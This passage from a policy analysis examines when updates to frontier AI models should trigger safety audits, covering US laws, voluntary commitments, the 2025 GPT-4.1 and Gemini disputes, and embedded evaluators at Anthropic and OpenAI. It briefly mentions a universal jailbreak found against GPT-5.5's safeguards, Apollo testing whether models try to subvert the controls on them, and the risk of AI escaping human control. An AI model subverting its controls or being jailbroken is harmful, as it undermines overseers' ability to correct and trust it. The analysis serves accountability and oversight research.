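The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. NIST has only a consulting role in setting up the process.

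Choosing models by a benchmark is in principle better than choosing them by compute, because the benchmark measures a dangerous ability directly. But this benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model could become much more dangerous in biology without qualifying. It also works for updates only if someone runs it on each new version, which the order does not require.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the selection works. The government finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that a records request then produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly". In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects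 that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors because they do not depend on developers for money.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Those risks do not apply to a rule about when an updated model needs retesting, so the government could safely publish that rule.

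The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government has therefore intervened outside the voluntary process, but developers cannot plan their audits around such interventions.

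At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. It includes independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Because the commitment is voluntary, skipping an audit after a large update would not in itself break the law.

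### Federal bills that could replace the state rules

Two proposals in Congress would override state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, it would rise about 3.5 times between audits, just under Anthropic's old fourfold limit. But the audits would still be scheduled by time rather than by growth in compute. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

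Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This bill, too, would override state AI laws. If either proposal passed before 2028, Illinois might never carry out its first audit.

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules if the federal version is at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits. Similar provisions in California and New York apply only to incident reporting.

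### Changes A to D under the state laws

Suppose Model M's developer is large enough for all the duties to apply and operates in all three states after their laws take effect.

| Change | Report under the state laws | Federal cyber benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A: new pre-training run | Required by the time of release, as a new frontier model | Relevant if the model is good enough at hacking |
| B: reinforcement learning with large cyber gains | Required if the change counts as substantial under the developer's framework | Well suited to this change, if the developer submits the model |
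| C: another company's fine-tuning on legal documents | None from that company | Unlikely to matter |
| D: new tools and customer fine-tuning | Unclear, because the weights do not change | Relevant only if testers use the new tools |

Change A would fall outside the state laws only if it used no more than 10^26 FLOP. To reach six times Model M's effective compute within that limit, the developer would need algorithms at least 18 times as efficient.

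Model M was already above the compute threshold before the reinforcement learning in Change B began. A developer would find it hard to argue in good faith that tripling the success rate on cyber tasks is not substantial, since the laws name cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk. But under a framework that measured change only by compute or a general index, the change could still count as not substantial. In Illinois, the next annual auditor could check whether the developer had applied its framework correctly, but the new version might have been public for most of a year by then.

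The company behind Change C used 3×10^23 FLOP, about 1/300 of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer. If it trains its own copy of the weights, these laws do not clearly require anyone to check whether the legal version still refuses dangerous requests.

Change D exposes a gap in the laws. They define deployment to include making a model available for modification or for combination with other software, which describes customer fine-tuning and new tools quite well. But developers must report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and Model M is neither if only its tools and access have changed. The developer's earlier report may now give the wrong intended uses and restrictions, yet the laws don't explicitly require the developer to correct it. New York's office could close this gap with a rule that treats a major change in tools or fine-tuning access as a substantial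 modification.

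## Who decides how large a change is

Under the American state laws, the EU's Code of Practice and the companies' own policies, the developer is the first to judge how large a change is. In the EU, the AI Office can dispute that judgement, but the companies' policies add few checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for significant decisions, and that seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

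Developers have an incentive to call a change small, because they can then release sooner and spend less. If they are wrong, they may never find out, whereas they see the delay and expense of an unnecessary full audit immediately. Even honest staff may gradually become more lenient if they only ever notice the unnecessary audits.

### Ways of making a change look small

| Method | Example with Model M | Public evidence |
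|---|---|---|
| Calling a release experimental or non-frontier | The developer releases Change A as a "preview" | Google and OpenAI each used such a label in 2025 to explain a missing safety report |
| Splitting training into stages | Three rounds of training use 10% of M's compute each, under a rule that ignores any single round below 15% | Possible, but no clear case |
| Choosing tests that show little gain | The developer reports only a general index for Change B | Possible, but no clear case |
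| Comparing with the previous version | Many small updates each pass, and nobody adds them up | Possible, but no clear case of deliberate use |

Only the first method has a clear public record. That record shows that companies relied on a label, but it doesn't show that they chose the label to avoid an audit.

A developer that chooses which test to report could mislead people without outright dishonesty. Suppose a new version's true gain in effective compute is 4.5-fold, just over a fourfold trigger, and each test estimates the natural logarithm of the gain with a standard error of 0.5. A single test has a 41% chance of putting the gain below fourfold. With five such tests whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 93%. A developer that wants a lighter audit could therefore nearly always find a respectable test to justify it, unless it had to name the test before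 seeing any results.

### The disputes of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company reported that the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. But a spokesperson said that it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also argued the model introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with it.

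This defence is reasonable in principle, since a model less capable than one already examined may need only a comparison with it. But outsiders could not check the comparison, because OpenAI published no safety report at launch. A model can also affect many people without being at the frontier. Jurinčić, whose company SplxAI tests AI security, told CyberScoop that many businesses would probably upgrade to GPT-4.1 from OpenAI's most popular enterprise model. SplxAI's team needed four to five hours to write effective security instructions for the new model, and a less technical business would be far more likely to reuse its old ones.

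In the same week, OpenAI published its 2025 Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

Google's case was harder to defend. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, even as it advertised the model as its most capable and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", according to Fortune (2025). Anyone could use it for free. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. That label might warn users that the model could change or disappear, but it does not make a free public release less risky.

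Google published a six-page card later in April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version. Google said it shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after the release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported in August that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments.

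These two disputes were mainly about what the companies published, but a third was about the testing itself. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true, because automated comparisons take only days. But trials with human participants, which are among the main tools for examining a model near a threshold, need more than a few days.

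### Similar cases in 2026

The closest parallel in 2026 is a numerical estimate from Anthropic. In a public report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". That figure matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

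METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it made the company look further from the threshold than the private estimate did.

Developers also judge whether their own safeguards are good enough for a wide release. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the general public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous cyber requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert effort, and objected that outsiders could not know whether the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic chose not to send Mythos 5.1 to the institute, so the institute could not check the company's own view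 of the model.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that a company may sometimes need to relax its rules, but argues that it should need much stronger reasons to do so when a release is pending. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count. This is sound because a developer benefits most from a lenient reading of its rules in the days before a release.

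### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under Version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a Risk Report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

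The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors) can each decide that a report meets the second condition. The Trust can also request a review in other cases. But Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. In November, it stated that it had crossed the research threshold because of its overall progress, but concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Because the first condition refers to a model, the filing alone may not have made a review mandatory.

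Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. They must have no financial interest in the company and no family, romantic or household ties to its staff. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise Anthropic's conduct and its redactions as long as they do not disclose confidential information. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

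Anthropic has also obtained reviews that it was not required to get. METR read an unredacted version of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For the section on automated research in the February Risk Report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public report (METR, 2026), so a review can change what the public reads.

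The mandatory review covers Risk Reports but not the decision that a new model is too similar to earlier ones to need a separate analysis. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but does not review the substance of its judgements. The most direct internal safeguard may be that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports and can report violations anonymously.

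### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and share their conclusions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR's team has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

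A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms are narrower than Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Ongoing | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and staff | Four months | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request |
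| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected alignment evaluations | Six weeks | One report, with redactions at OpenAI's request and no results on internal-only models |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

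Apollo's team of six will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of those limits. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

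*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports critics' view that the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. These are serious omissions, because employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for these assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

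Redaction limits even the deeper arrangement at Anthropic. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help its competitors. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing.

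Redactions mattered much less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The two exercises covered different subjects, but deeper access would plausibly turn up more evidence that a company wants to keep secret. When that evidence is redacted, the public has to trust the assessor's judgement instead of the developer's.

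*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that an auditor's private verdict is a poor basis for safety standards. Accounting has settled methods for verifying a company's books, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. If experts can read the same evidence in several ways, as METR found at Anthropic, a private verdict is much less useful than evidence other researchers can examine.

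### Whether continuous access replaces triggers

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the best case for continuous access. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An assessor already working inside the company can notice such problems without waiting for the developer to call a change significant.

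Continuous access therefore reduces the need for triggers but does not remove it. Six people cannot examine every run at a company that trains many models at once, so they have to judge which changes matter enough to examine. An assessor has less stake in an early release than the company does, but publishing the assessor's rule for choosing runs would still help others see what the rule would miss.

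OpenAI's agreements also leave part of the choice to the developer. According to the plan Mowshowitz quotes, METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. A change like B, which took little compute, could happen in a smaller run that METR does not see. Transluce's six-week pilot began in early December, so it will end by late January, before any February release.

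METR's other approach, planned in its November 2025 progress report (METR, 2025), is to periodically assess each company as a whole instead of a single model. This avoids classifying individual changes and should catch capability that builds up gradually across many releases. But like Illinois's annual audits, it could miss a sudden large change for months.

Assessors also lack the power to act on what they find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in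 concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check, since METR publicly disputed how Anthropic had described its own acceleration. A useful compromise would let an assessor demand a deeper audit but never approve a lighter one, much as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could once add an assessment but not cancel one.

Regulators can check a developer's estimates without its permission. The EU's AI Office has too few staff to examine every update, but it has the power to demand information. It could require a list of every change since the last full audit, with the developer's estimate of each gain, and recheck a random sample. If a developer made 20 updates in a year and wrongly called three of them small, rechecking five at random would find at least one of the three about 60% of the time. California can fine a developer for violating the developer's own framework, but *Evaluating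 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

### The supply of evaluators and the cost of their work

The evidence on capacity is thin, but it suggests that few organisations can do this work. In October, Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI named four, including METR, so the two companies had announced six organisations in total. Access alone would not make a new organisation useful. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

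Some of the six are also less independent than others. Mowshowitz relays press reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's assessments are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

Neither company has published what its programme costs, but staff time gives a rough idea. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or 24 person-months. At an assumed $20,000 per person per month, that is $480,000 before computing costs. This falls within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of assurance. A developer that released a model every 16 days, as Google did in the autumn, would release seven or eight during those four months.

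Money is a small obstacle for developers but a larger one for evaluators who want to stay independent of them. Transluce is accepting only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, so it has to pay its staff from other sources. That protects its independence, but the number of such audits will grow only as fast as donors or governments are willing to fund them.
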